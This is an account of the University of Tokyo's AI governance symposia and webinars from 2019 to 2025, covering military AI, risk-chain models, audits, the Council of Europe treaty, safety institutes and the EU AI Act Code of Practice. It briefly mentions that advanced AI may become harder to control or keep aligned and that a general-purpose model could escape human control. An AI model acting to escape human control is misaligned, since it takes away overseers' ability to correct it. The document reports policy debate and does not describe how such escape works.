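# The University of Tokyo's AI governance symposia and seminars

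## The research unit and its first AI events, 2019 to 2021

The Technology Governance Policy Research Unit ("the Unit") studies how societies manage the risks of new technology. It is part of the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives ("the Institute"). Since 2019 the Unit and its partners have held public symposia, seminars and webinars on artificial intelligence (AI) governance, with speakers from universities, governments, companies and international organisations.

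The university opened the Institute for Future Initiatives in April 2019. The Institute describes its purpose as interdisciplinary research, with partners outside the university, on the future of the planet and human society. The Unit is about ten years older and dates from 18 December 2008, according to *Technology Governance Policy Research Unit*, a web page from its earlier home, the Policy Alternatives Research Institute. AI is one of several subjects the Unit studies. The Institute for Future Initiatives also lists Unit projects on the energy transition, food safety, climate engineering, and risks in space and cyberspace. The Unit's stated concern in all of them is that too little regulation lets risks grow, while too much can halt research.

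Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor of public policy, directed the Unit in its earlier home and remains its senior figure. *The Challenge of Governance in an Era of Rapid Technological Innovation* (Shiroyama, 2017) treats nuclear energy, space and AI as cases of one problem, in which ministries, engineers, companies and citizens must together weigh a technology's risks against its benefits. From 2018 to 2022 he led a publicly funded project worth 34 million yen on the governance of new information technology and biotechnology. Arisa Ema, who runs the Unit's AI work, was one of his co-investigators. Ema held posts at the Institute from April 2019 to October 2023, then moved to Tokyo College, another institute of the university, which co-hosted the later events.

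"AI governance" means the laws, standards, guidelines and internal procedures for developing and using AI responsibly. Hard law is binding legislation with penalties, while soft law consists of guidelines and codes that organisations are not legally required to follow. Japan began with soft law. According to the Washington think tank CSIS (2025), the communications ministry issued draft principles for AI research in April 2016, and draft guidelines followed in July 2017. CSIS also finds that Japan's AI strategies have put less weight on governance than those of other countries. Shiroyama's project favoured soft law. *Global Governance of the New Information Technology and Biotechnology*, the project's entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, includes the importance of soft law among the findings.

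Two later institutions recur in the events. The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and it produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) is a government-backed body created in 2024.

### The format of the events

A typical event lasts about two hours. The organisers invite one or more experts from abroad, and in later years also officials and company staff. After the talks, a panel usually chaired by Ema takes questions, and interpreters translate between English and Japanese when needed. Admission is normally free. The University of Tokyo's *International Symposium* (2019), the public notice for the first symposium, invited even junior high school students.

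The organisers publish a report after each event. Ema, who chaired the events, wrote most of the early ones. Her reports describe the invited talks at length, cover the panel in a few lines, and barely mention open disagreement.

Ema's own list of project events starts in April 2017, before the Institute for Future Initiatives existed, with workshops on "Ethically Aligned Design", a set of guidelines from the engineering association IEEE. It continues in 2018 with lectures on human enhancement and European privacy law. The Institute's part begins in 2019. Its *Events* calendar lists two AI events that October, a conference with German and French partners on environmental problems and a lecture on sustainable energy. Between December 2019 and March 2021, the Institute hosted or co-hosted six events specifically on AI governance.

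### Restraint and responsibility in war

The first of the six, "AI Governance and Security", took place on 6 December 2019 in a hall for a hundred people. The Institute hosted it with two other university bodies, the Science, Technology, and Innovation Governance programme and the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center.

Toni Erskine, professor of international politics at the Australian National University, spoke first. She argued that public debate had focused on "killer robots", future weapons that would choose and kill targets without human intervention, and had overlooked a risk already present. Armed forces already use automated weapons that keep a human "in the loop", and decision-support systems that help people select targets. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives' *International Symposium* (2019), she claimed that these existing tools threaten hard-won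 international principles of restraint in the use of force by changing how people deliberate, how they act, and whether they still see themselves as responsible.

Erskine divided the possible bearers of responsibility in war into humans, institutions and "intelligent artefacts". She used the term "misplaced responsibility" for the mistake of assuming that a machine can answer for decisions and actions that are in fact human. Several things encourage this mistake: the machine's reasoning may be a black box, people who believe that the machine decides may show less restraint, and people readily see machines as persons. To illustrate the last point, she described a colonel who halted a military test in which a mine-sweeping robot had its "limbs" blown off, because, he said, the test was inhumane. She argued that people who feel for a robot in this way are likely to misjudge its capacities in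 other ways too, which is dangerous on a battlefield.

The story is good evidence that soldiers can sympathise with machines, but weaker evidence that they will shift blame onto them. Ema's report records no case in which a targeting aid made anyone less restrained. The argument does have the advantage of not relying on a forecast about future weapons. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not solve Erskine's problem, because every system she had in mind keeps a human in the loop.

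Taylor Reynolds, technology policy director of MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative and a member of an AI expert group at the OECD, was more hopeful about the technology. He said he used to wait two hours for a taxi in Paris, and that ride-sharing services had cut such waits dramatically. His main point was that the value of explainability, the ability to give reasons for a system's output, depends on the use. Many people will accept a system that reliably detects cancer without giving reasons, but in university admissions they would probably want reasons, even if the system were less accurate. He also said that bias in training data can affect results. If Westerners label the wedding pictures used to train a model, it will miss weddings where the bride and groom dress differently, and facial recognition can work better for some skin tones than for others. Reynolds wanted AI to serve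 developing countries as well as rich ones, and asked whether policymakers in either were ready to regulate it with enough agility.

Shiroyama and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, the director of the Next Generation center, joined the two speakers for the panel. They discussed how to divide responsibility within a complex system of humans and machines, and how to train people who can handle its technical, legal and ethical sides together. The report does not give any panellist's position on either question. It ends with a shared idea for further work between the three universities.

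### From principles to tools

Three days later the Institute and a group named AIR hosted a smaller lecture, in English and for thirty people, by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng had led the drafting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which call among other things for continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Companies, non-profit groups and governments had by then issued their own principles, and Zeng argued that the different sets complement one another rather than compete. Listeners asked what was distinctive about the Chinese principles and how Chinese industry had received them. Ema records these questions, but not Zeng's answers, in the Institute for Future Initiatives' *イ・ゼン教授講演会「中国のAI原則」* (2019), and ends by suggesting that Japan should reconsider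 what it could contribute.

The Institute for Future Initiatives had planned a symposium on AI and justice, but because of the coronavirus it held a small closed workshop instead, on 13 March 2020. Irakli Beridze, who headed the Centre for AI and Robotics of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) in The Hague, divided criminal uses of AI into digital crime, such as automated hacking, physical crime, such as drones that recognise and attack a target, and political crime, above all fake video and audio. Police forces were beginning to use AI to process sound, images and text and to allocate resources. As an example of careful use, Beridze described a Norwegian police surveillance system that covered the people on screen with cartoon characters, according to the Institute's *Benefits and Risks of AI for Crime Prevention and Law Enforcement* (2020). He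 thought the world already had enough AI principles. UNICRI and Interpol were writing a toolkit of guidance and best practice for police, which each country could adapt to its own tolerance for risk.

Ema was also working on a tool, with Takashi Matsumoto, who worked at both the university and the accounting firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu. *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2020) started from the same dissatisfaction with principles. They argued that a company that ticks off a general checklist may lose sight of the risks that matter most for its own service. A harm also tends to have several causes. An unfair result, for example, can come from the data, the algorithm or the person who reads the output. In Japan, different firms often supply the data, build the model and run the service, so no single firm controls all the causes.

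The model has five steps. The first is to sort risk factors into three layers: the AI system, the service provider, and the user. This splits some familiar terms, such as "explainability", which becomes interpretability (showing technically what an AI model based its output on) and understandability (the provider's job of putting this in terms people can follow). In the second step, people from technical, legal and sales departments write down scenarios of what could go wrong and rank them by impact and likelihood. The third step is to find the factors behind each important scenario, and the fourth is to connect them across the layers in a line called the "risk chain". In the last step, the company chooses controls along the chain. It need not control every factor, because several imperfect controls in a row can reduce a risk that none of them would stop alone, as with the successive checks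 accountants use against fictitious sales.

The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services* (2022) applies this to hiring. An imaginary global firm, Company A, trains a model on past application forms and their results. For each new form the model gives a pass or fail and highlights the keywords that weighed most, and a member of the personnel (HR) department makes the decision. The firm expects a precision of 70%, which means that 70% of the applicants who pass the screening should go on to receive a job offer. The case lists sixteen risk scenarios, from punctuation marks that tip a result to staff who sell the winning keywords. Number thirteen is unfair prediction for a particular group, and its chain has eight links:

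| Layer | Who acts | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Company A's AI developers | 1. Review the data for bias. 2. Review how much weight each feature carries. |
| Service provider | Company A's HR department | 3. Check the model's tendencies for fairness. 4. Make clear for whom negative results remain likely, for example because data are scarce. 5. Agree with the group's other companies that the final decision is theirs. |
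| User | HR staff in the group companies | 6. Learn how accurate the model is and where it leans towards rejection. 7. Consider leaving the decision to a human. 8. Carry out the selection properly. |

In their 2020 paper, Matsumoto and Ema worked through an earlier version of the case with more concrete technical controls, such as balancing men and women in the training data and removing gender and nationality from the variables.

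The chain gives a practical answer to the question that the December 2019 panel had left open, because a named department is responsible for each control. Its weakness is that the last three links depend on an alert human, while scenario five in the same case is that HR staff rely too much on the AI. Using precision as the measure adds to the difficulty, because precision does not count the good applicants whom the screening turns away. Company A lacks the data to count them, and they are the people whom an unfair model would harm.

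Matsumoto and Ema used the model to examine thirty AI services in *Classification of "Values and objectives" and "Risk scenario" of AI Services*. *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel* describes how the electronics company NEC tried it in staff training. A case based on an invented company cannot show whether the model makes services safer.

### The pandemic, facial recognition and democracy

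On 9 October 2020 the Unit held a webinar on COVID-19 data in Asia with Seoul National University's AI Policy Initiative and Singapore Management University's Centre for AI and Data Governance. The Singapore centre's notes, which are much fuller than the Tokyo reports, record a dispute over China's centralised health code, the phone-based pass that people had to show to enter buildings. Zeng, speaking again, defended it. He said that systems critics call ethical may work less well, and that with a central database citizens at least know the government is to blame for a leak. Mark Findlay, the Singapore centre's director, doubted that any state keeps such a database for a single purpose, and objected to governments that ask for trust without proper accountability.

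Zeng himself supplied the best evidence for Findlay's doubt. In the Centre for AI and Data Governance's *Webinar Notes and Summary* (2020), he recounts that officials in Hangzhou, the first city to try the health code, considered extending it to data on sleep, smoking and drinking and sharing these with companies. A public backlash made them retreat. Zeng reasonably took this as proof that the authorities listen, but the plan was the kind of secondary use of the data that Findlay had in mind.

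Privacy by design did not guarantee trust either. Japan's contact-tracing app was anonymous, but only 6% of people had adopted it, compared with 16% for Singapore's, according to the moderator, Yong Lim. Ema attributed the reluctance partly to distrust of the authorities and partly to peer pressure, saying that many Japanese people feared the shame of infecting others more than the illness.

The next event was a student workshop on facial recognition, which the Institute and the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs ran on 8 and 9 February 2021. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives (2021), the students heard lectures on fairness, on responsible innovation and on AI and the Japanese constitution, joined a question session with the UN's Izumi Nakamitsu, and simulated a dialogue between the technology's stakeholders.

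"AI and Democracy" followed online on 25 March 2021, with the Fondation France Japon de l'EHESS, a Paris foundation, as co-host and Shiroyama as moderator. Vanessa Nurock, a philosopher at the University of Paris VIII, said the trouble with biased AI lies in how people read its results. They assume that output from biased data is objective, that what is objective is impartial, and that what is impartial is ethical. She called this the "artificialistic fallacy", after the naturalistic fallacy of treating facts as norms. One of her examples was the 2018 mayoral election in Tama, in western Tokyo, where campaigners presented an AI as a candidate, arguing that it would be more impartial.

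Akira Inoue, a political philosopher at the University of Tokyo, asked how AI could threaten democracy even if it worked properly. The answer depends on what one thinks democracy is for. If it exists to secure basic rights, the threat is mass data collection that invades privacy. If it exists to find correct answers, AI may strengthen the case for rule by experts. If it exists so that nobody has more power than anyone else, the threat is unequal access to information. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *International Symposium* (2021) also records Shiroyama pressing Inoue on why he had left out bias. Inoue replied that which biases matter depends on one's standpoint. Nurock agreed that some bias is welcome, as when scholarships favour poor children, but feared that AI would amplify biases already in the data.

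Shiroyama then asked what people should never delegate to machines. Inoue compared this to the old question in public administration of how much authority a democracy may delegate to its bureaucrats, and said the limits needed further research. Nurock said people should not delegate politics or ethics, because a machine cannot debate with citizens or feel compassion for them.

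## From AI principles to audits and AI safety, 2022 to 2024

By late 2022, speakers at the Tokyo events argued about how to get AI principles followed, and rarely about what those principles should be. Over the next two years they discussed a treaty, audits, a toolkit for the police and the new government institutes for AI safety.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

On 11 October 2022 the Institute held a seminar on an AI treaty, the first of its kind, that the Council of Europe had begun to negotiate. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union, and Japan is an observer. The Council has produced more than 200 treaties, according to the Consulate-General of Japan in Strasbourg's *欧州評議会AIに関する委員会（CAI）AI条約交渉の概要* (2023). Countries outside Europe can join some of these treaties, and Japan joined the convention on cybercrime in 2012.

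The speakers included two members of the consulate's staff. Iwaki and Hirano (2022), in *欧州評議会AIに関する委員会 AI条約起草交渉の現状*, described talks among 52 countries, which large technology companies attended without a vote. The negotiators planned a framework convention, which binds countries to common goals but lets each choose how to meet them. They had not settled whether to cover technology with both civilian and military uses, or how to define AI so that the definition would outlast current technology. Iwaki and Hirano expected looser rules than those of the EU's AI Act, then still a bill, because the countries negotiating the convention had more varied positions. They also wondered whether the negotiators could finish by November 2023, as planned.

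When the Institute returned to the subject at an online event on 11 July 2023, the Council had published a draft and moved the target to May 2024. Ema asked five experts what Japan should do. Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University warned that a treaty with no room for Japan's soft law would hold back Japanese innovation, and wanted to keep even the option of deliberately not regulating AI for now. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN preferred to deal with bad effects once they appeared. Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University thought the parties should agree that governments must not use AI to suppress their citizens' rights, but leave the methods open so that many democracies could join.

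Yuko Harayama, professor emeritus at Tohoku University, saw a limit to this flexibility. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives, she said a country might create a new body or rely on voluntary audits, but would have to do something of the kind. Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer at Kyoto University, saw the treaty as a way to speed up domestic AI governance. Nakagawa's advice was the hardest to reconcile with the draft, which required countries to have risks assessed and prevented before any harm occurred.

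The five experts and Ema then wrote a recommendation to the Japanese government, *International Collaboration in AI Governance* (Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2023). They urged the government to identify the laws that the treaty would affect, develop a method of risk assessment, and decide soon who would oversee compliance. They paid particular attention to the word "already" in the draft treaty, which allowed exceptions to its principles, for public safety among other reasons, only where domestic law or international obligations already permitted them. Japan dealt with AI mostly through guidelines and had few such laws. Ema and colleagues therefore advised the negotiators to find out whether guidelines would count as domestic law and, if necessary, to argue for deleting "already".

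The negotiators finished the treaty in March 2024 under "huge time pressure", according to a participant quoted by EuroDIG (2025). The Council adopted it that May, and Japan signed it in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2025). By April 2025, thirteen other countries and the EU had signed. The treaty applies to public bodies and to private ones acting for them. For all other companies, each country can either apply the treaty's rules or take other suitable measures, but it must declare which. The treaty does not cover national defence.

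The final text thus leaves Japan much of the freedom that Jitsuzumi and Ichikawa had asked for. There is no evidence that their advice caused this, and the United States and other observers had also wanted a treaty that many countries could join.

### Putting principles into practice

On 7 March 2023, between the two treaty seminars and three months after ChatGPT's public release, the Institute invited four foreign experts to discuss how organisations could turn AI principles into practice. Just over thirty people came, and others watched online.

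Gregory Allen, who directed AI governance work at CSIS, said that following principles is very different from demonstrating that one follows them, especially in an organisation with hundreds of thousands of employees. His example of failure was a Dutch system for child benefit applications, whose discriminatory algorithm had affected thousands of people. He noted that some of the existing safety rules still apply if an airline puts machine learning into an aircraft, so he did not conclude that every use of AI needs a new law.

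Rebecca Finlay headed the Partnership on AI, a body of more than a hundred companies, universities, media organisations and non-profit groups. She argued that norms influence practice more when a community develops them together. Karine Perset, the head of the OECD's AI unit, wanted to adapt the OECD's existing guidance on responsible business conduct instead of building a system from scratch. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Report on International Trends in AI Governance* (2023) reports her as saying that the time was "not yet right" to prepare society for AI, but this is a translation error. In the institute's Japanese version, she says that the time is now. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London asked engineers to consider a system's effects on society at every step of its design, which he said would require changing the culture of their organisations.

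The panelists disagreed on what to do first about ChatGPT and similar systems. Leslie objected that OpenAI made users, rather than itself, responsible for how they used its service, and he wanted policymakers to act in advance. Allen thought people first had to learn to assess what such systems can really do. Better assessment would also help policymakers, but users remain responsible while policymakers wait for it.

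Allen wanted Japan to help write technical standards. Finlay said middle powers such as Canada and Japan could shape international norms, and Perset hoped more Japanese experts would join the international debate, if only as individuals. Many of the panellists hoped Japan's G7 presidency would make national rules "interoperable", so that companies and governments under different rules could still work together. Later that month the Unit addressed a recommendation to the G7 summit. In it, the Institute for Future Initiatives recalled that Japan's 2016 draft guidelines had started an international discussion. The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May.

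### Auditing AI

Audits are one way to provide the proof Allen had asked for. Ema's project had held a panel called "Future Audit – The Future of Auditing AI-based Service" before the first treaty seminar. In June 2022 Ema and five others formed a study group, which met about once a month, interviewed experts, and published the Institute for Future Initiatives' *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) that October. The report argues for AI audits, and three of the group's six members worked for Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, a firm that might sell them.

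The group noticed that people who discuss "AI audits" often mean different things by the term. Slides in the Institute for Future Initiatives' *AIガバナンスに資するAI監査の実践に向けて* (2023) show this with three hypothetical people. One wants to use AI to speed up ordinary auditing, another wants a company's own auditors to check the accuracy of its sensors, and the third wants an outside firm to examine a bank's lending model. The group dealt only with audits of AI, not with auditors' use of AI.

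Such an audit can examine the AI system itself or the internal controls of the organisation that provides it. If the AI judges job applications and interview recordings, an auditor of the system would look at the trained model and the past personnel data used to train it. An auditor of the controls would check whether the company had written a test plan and whether someone had approved the results before release. In both cases the auditor needs a "proof proposition", the claim that the audit tests, for example that the output contains no inappropriate bias.

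The work falls to three kinds of organisation:

| | Who does it | What it offers | Its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | A department of the company, independent of its developers and risk managers | Can examine any stage, from planning to disposal | Looks to others for specialist knowledge and criteria |
| External audit | An independent firm | An opinion on which outsiders can rely | Follows strict rules and usually comes after development |
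| Standards and certification | Bodies such as ISO and IEEE write standards, and certification bodies check conformity | Common criteria for both kinds of audit | Had no established standard for AI audits by September 2023 |

The Institute's study group named five obstacles to AI audits. The technology is complex, and a system that keeps learning may behave differently by the time anyone reads the audit. Japan had no institutional framework for AI audits. Criteria are hard to set because fairness, for instance, has several technical definitions, and a system may be unable to meet them all at once. It is unclear how far an audit should extend when a product relies on outside vendors, public software libraries and data labellers. Auditors fear legal liability, and companies have little reason to pay for an audit that no Japanese law requires. The group also expected the public to be disappointed,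 because people may take an audit as a guarantee that the AI is always right when it covers only the company's controls.

On 13 November 2023 the Institute presented these findings to accountants, internal auditors and a standards expert at an online event. On the first panel, staff of four large audit firms described further obstacles from their own work. Ichihara of EY ShinNihon said that nobody could reproduce and check the behaviour of a generative AI system at a realistic cost. The panellist from the audit firm AZSA pointed out that a company can easily falsify an accuracy score because, unlike a figure in a set of accounts, it cannot be checked against other figures. He saw this as both a difficulty for auditors and a reason to have them.

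The Institute for Future Initiatives' *AI ガバナンスに資する AI 監査の実践に向けて* (2023) records that the second panel discussed how to divide the work. Akoshima, an internal auditor, hoped for expertise from external auditors and criteria from the standards bodies. Sato of Deloitte, a member of the study group, said that internal auditors could make up for the rigidity of external audits. He also argued that the law should make audits compulsory for all the organisations concerned, because voluntary effort would not be enough. Another speaker preferred to start with whatever auditors could already do.

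Sato's argument follows from the group's finding that neither auditors nor companies have much incentive to begin. But the group had also found that auditors lacked agreed criteria, which a legal duty would not create. Hiroshi Naka, a professor at the Institute and a board member of the international Institute of Internal Auditors, added that countries differ in how much risk they accept, so without a common approach to risk management they could end up with several sets of criteria.

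### A toolkit for the police

A week later, on 20 November, Tokyo College held a webinar on the toolkit for police forces that Beridze had described in 2020. Interpol and UNICRI had published it in June 2023. Ema, Udagawa and colleagues (2023), in *法執行機関の AI システム導入に向けた取組みと AI ガバナンス*, explain that the toolkit includes guidance, a workbook and a risk questionnaire. For each risk, a police force rates likelihood and impact on five-level scales and multiplies the two numbers, which helps it decide where to use limited resources. A known weakness of this method is that a rare catastrophe can get the same score as a frequent nuisance.

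Japanese police had been using AI since 2022 to rank the more than 400,000 reports of suspicious financial transactions they receive each year. They were also testing systems that recognise car models in security footage and find drug-related posts on social media. Ema and colleagues suggested that Japan begin with the questions about individual systems and leave the toolkit's assessment of whole organisations for later. The National Police Agency may develop a system that prefectural forces use, which makes it hard to say which organisation to assess. INTERPOL's *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices* announced a new version in early 2024, with more examples and case studies.

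### What "safety" means

By 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan had set up AI safety institutes. The Institute for Future Initiatives and Tokyo College held a seminar on 28 March 2024 because, as the Institute wrote in the invitation, countries may differ in what they consider safe and which threats they emphasise. The seminar was attended by 178 people online and about 30 in person.

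Inma Martinez chaired the expert group of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body on responsible AI. She said that cultures understand "safety" differently but agree on "trustworthiness", by which she meant that a system works technically. She did not want a single culture to define AI for everyone. When Shiroyama later pressed the panel on the word "safety", Martinez answered that it is about preventing harm. People who disagree about safety are likely to disagree about what counts as harm, so her answer does little to resolve the disagreement.

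Her colleague Cyrus Hodes, who led the Partnership's project on the safety of generative AI, saw the danger in the systems themselves. As they become more sophisticated, they may become harder to control, make robust and keep "aligned" with human values. He proposed technical remedies: audits, evaluations and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at the AI developer Anthropic, described safety as making sure people can use AI reliably and without danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company first published in September 2023 and has since revised, set "AI Safety Levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for greater risks. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives' *International Trends in AI Safety and Governance* (2024), he thought abstract risks could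 not justify a moratorium on AI development, and that people should consider one only if concrete evidence showed that precautions might be insufficient.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said that a country's choice of ministry for its AI safety institute shows what it cares about. In her view, the United States placed its institute in the Department of Commerce because it understood safety more broadly than Britain did, including the economy and the harm that AI already does. She also described American AI policy as consistent from one administration to the next. That consistency ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The United States and Britain later dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

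Hickok agreed with the others that national rules should be interoperable, but she warned against reducing the protection of human rights to the few elements that all countries share. Her warning is relevant to Martinez's position, because if each culture may define safety for itself, the definitions may share few elements, and governments that base their cooperation on those will have agreed to very little. Martinez would presumably reply that a longer list of elements would reflect one particular culture's views. The speakers did not resolve this, and both women then praised Japan for bringing countries together.

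Yoichi Iida, who negotiated for Japan's communications ministry, said that diplomats had discussed safety and trust together in international talks and had avoided defining safety. He thought they would need a detailed definition once they began to take concrete measures. Ema, the moderator, then asked the panel to consider the use of AI to keep people safe, for instance by the police, as well as the safety of AI itself. Using AI for safety can conflict with other values even when the AI itself is perfectly safe. A facial recognition system that never made a mistake could help to catch criminals and still invade the privacy of everyone who walked past the camera.

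Shiroyama concluded, unlike Iida, that it was better not to attempt a detailed definition, and he asked for a common vocabulary and shared know-how instead. He also called the choice between hard and soft law too simple, since countries learn by starting from abstract principles and comparing their experience. His view suits diplomacy, where a strict definition might drive countries away, but Iida has the better case inside a safety institute, whose staff must decide what to test and what result counts as a failure.

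Takeo Hoshi, an economist at Tokyo College, closed by noting that financial crises have kept happening despite governments' many attempts to make the financial system safe. He therefore advised preparing for AI crises as well as trying to prevent them.

### What officials and companies said

The same day's networking event was about practice in Japan. Shoji Watanabe, who directed science and technology policy at the Cabinet Office, contrasted Japan's soft law with the EU's legislation and the US approach, which left most matters to industry but required developers of large general-purpose models to report to the government. He asked whether Japan should do nothing. Some people thought the government's interest in legislation was sudden and hasty, and he replied that the ruling party's documents had announced it earlier. A bill followed, which parliament passed in May 2025. The EU-Japan Centre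 describes it as an attempt to promote innovation and respond to risks together.

Akiko Murakami became the first head of Japan AISI in February 2024 while also serving as chief digital officer of an insurance company, according to Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Is AI a Friend or Foe of Humans?* (2024). She wanted to ensure that nobody had to build AI without guidelines. She would also consider a system for approving the private organisations that certify AI, similar to what the audit study group had wanted for auditors.

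Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation, presented a catalogue of tested methods for responsible AI, because she too thought principles alone were not enough. The next speakers had one minute each and came from eleven Japanese organisations and local branches of foreign firms, including Toyota, NEC, Microsoft Japan, Amazon Web Services and the city of Kobe. The start-up rinna spoke about closing a chat service for the general public, and PwC Consulting spoke about how controlling AI risks affects return on investment.

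In the discussion, participants worried that several sets of rules would apply to AI in Japan at once, and that some sectors would get much more detailed rules than others. Some suggested that organisations with expertise in each sector should write the rules. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *A Networking Event to Share AI Governance Practices and Challenges* (2024) also records a complaint that Japanese companies that buy AI rather than make it want to hear that "as long as we do this, we will be fine". Some participants doubted that this was the right attitude. The study group had feared that the public would take the same false comfort from audits.

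### Lectures and a citizens' workshop

Between July and November 2024 the project held two lectures and a workshop. The first lecture, "Peace, security and Artificial Intelligence", was on 12 July. The second, "Towards Building Multicultural and Multilingual Safe Large Language Models", was on 11 November. It was about making language models safe across languages and cultures, a practical aspect of the differences Martinez had described in March.

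The workshop, on Saturday 24 August, was part of the Global AI Dialogues, a series that researchers at the Technical University of Munich lead in several countries. About sixty people came to the university to discuss generative AI, facial recognition, or AI that helps officials respond to child abuse. The organisers had sent them background material, and four experts gave short introductions. The participants then worked in groups of five or six for about two hours.

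Each group began by trying out its technology. The group assigned to child abuse, for example, used a tool for assessing whether a child is safe. Each group then chose a "what if" question, such as what would happen if public services adopted the technology, and listed possible consequences. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives, participants judged whether each consequence was good or bad and rated its impact and probability. They then agreed on a goal for society and worked backwards to identify the steps that would lead to it. Murakami commented on the results at the end. The organisers planned to compare them with the results of workshops held in Germany and Nigeria at about the same time.

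## Webinars on the EU AI Act, December 2024 to July 2025

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, is the first comprehensive law on AI. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks), such as the large language models behind chatbots. To help providers of these models comply, the EU invited experts from inside and outside Europe to draft a voluntary Code of Practice.

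About 1,000 people joined the drafting, but only about three came from Japan: Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University, Jitsuzumi from the 2023 treaty seminar, and Muneki Nemoto, who manages AI risk for the telecoms group NTT. Jitsuzumi had sent the only response from Japan to an earlier worldwide survey, and one of two from Asia, according to Tokyo College's *Dealing with the Brussels Effect*. At Ema's suggestion, the three began explaining the Act to Japanese companies while there was still time to comment on the drafts.

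Tokyo College, the Institute and the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center hosted five webinars. Japan AISI, an Osaka University research centre and the Japan Deep Learning Association supported the series. Each webinar lasted about an hour, and the first had 583 viewers. The series took its title from the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread beyond the EU because foreign companies and governments adapt to them.

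### How the Act can reach a Japanese company

At the first webinar, Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University explained the two ways the Act can apply directly to companies outside the EU. It applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. It also applies to companies outside the EU that provide or use an AI system whose output is used in the EU. A Japanese firm that ranks job applicants for its German branch could fall under this second rule even if it sells nothing in Europe.

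The Act could also affect Japanese firms indirectly, through contract work. If a firm helps develop a general-purpose model for a client that must follow the Act, the client may ask the firm for documents and information. The speakers worried most that the Act could affect firms through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on one's own data. Many Japanese companies fine-tune foreign models, and in December 2024 Kudo could not say how much fine-tuning would make a company the provider of a new model.

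The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses a "systemic risk", such as the risk that it makes biological weapons easier to develop or escapes human control, the provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

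### From the first draft to the final Code

| Webinar | Text under discussion | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | First draft of the Code | Objectives, measures and performance indicators, all still rough |
| 15 January 2025 | Second draft | More detail and many more indicators |
| 19 March 2025 | Third draft | 18 commitments instead of 21, no indicators, a standard documentation form |
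| 12 May 2025 | Draft guidelines from the European Commission | Who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model |
| 28 July 2025 | Final Code and final guidelines | A safety chapter of 40 pages instead of 60, firmer copyright duties |

Jitsuzumi's complaint about the first draft was that it encouraged companies to consider publishing information that the Act does not require them to publish. In January Kudo said that the drafters had responded to many such comments, though some duties had become stricter without much explanation. The third draft came about three weeks late, which she put down to a dispute within the EU over simplifying its AI rules. (In the Japanese report on the March webinar, the abbreviation CoP is expanded as "Community of Practice". It stands for Code of Practice.)

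At the March webinar, Murakami took the renaming of Britain's institute to the AI Security Institute as a sign that the world was moving towards looser regulation. She said several times that the EU was regulating in order to lead innovation, and she did not think it wanted to stop innovation.

Pressure on the EU grew before the final version of the Code. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives, Kudo said in July that the US government had asked the EU in late April to withdraw the Code, and that 45 European companies had asked it on 3 July to postpone the rules on general-purpose models. The EU kept to its timetable. A Meta executive announced that the company would not sign the Code, while Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI were expected to sign.

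Signing the Code makes it easier to show compliance with the Act, but the speakers described its legal effect differently. Naohiro Furukawa, a lawyer at the AI company ABEJA, said that a company that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the Act. Jitsuzumi said in July that following the Code does not automatically satisfy the Act, and that a company may choose its own method if it is ready to explain it. Both agreed that the Code was optional.

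Furukawa had tried filling in the documentation form and found it easy, since most items needed only a short outline. He expected start-ups to struggle with the safety and security chapter, which lacked concrete examples. Copyright could be an even bigger obstacle, because a company that collected training data lawfully in Japan may have broken EU rules and cannot easily fix this without retraining the model.

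### Thresholds and a fine-tuning example

The Commission dealt with fine-tuning in separate guidelines, and the May webinar was about the draft. Anyone could comment on the draft until 22 May 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The Japanese report on the July webinar dates the start of the consultation to April 2024, but it opened on 22 April 2025.

The guidelines rely on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Kazuhiro Yoshinaga of NEC warned viewers not to confuse FLOP with FLOPS, the number of operations per second. He compared FLOP to a car's odometer and FLOPS to its speedometer.

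In July Jitsuzumi presented three thresholds, which match those in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

- **General-purpose model:** more than 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text.
- **Presumed systemic risk:** more than 10^25 FLOP.
- **New provider through modification:** more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

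The first and third are only indicative. A model above 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model below that threshold may be general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk.

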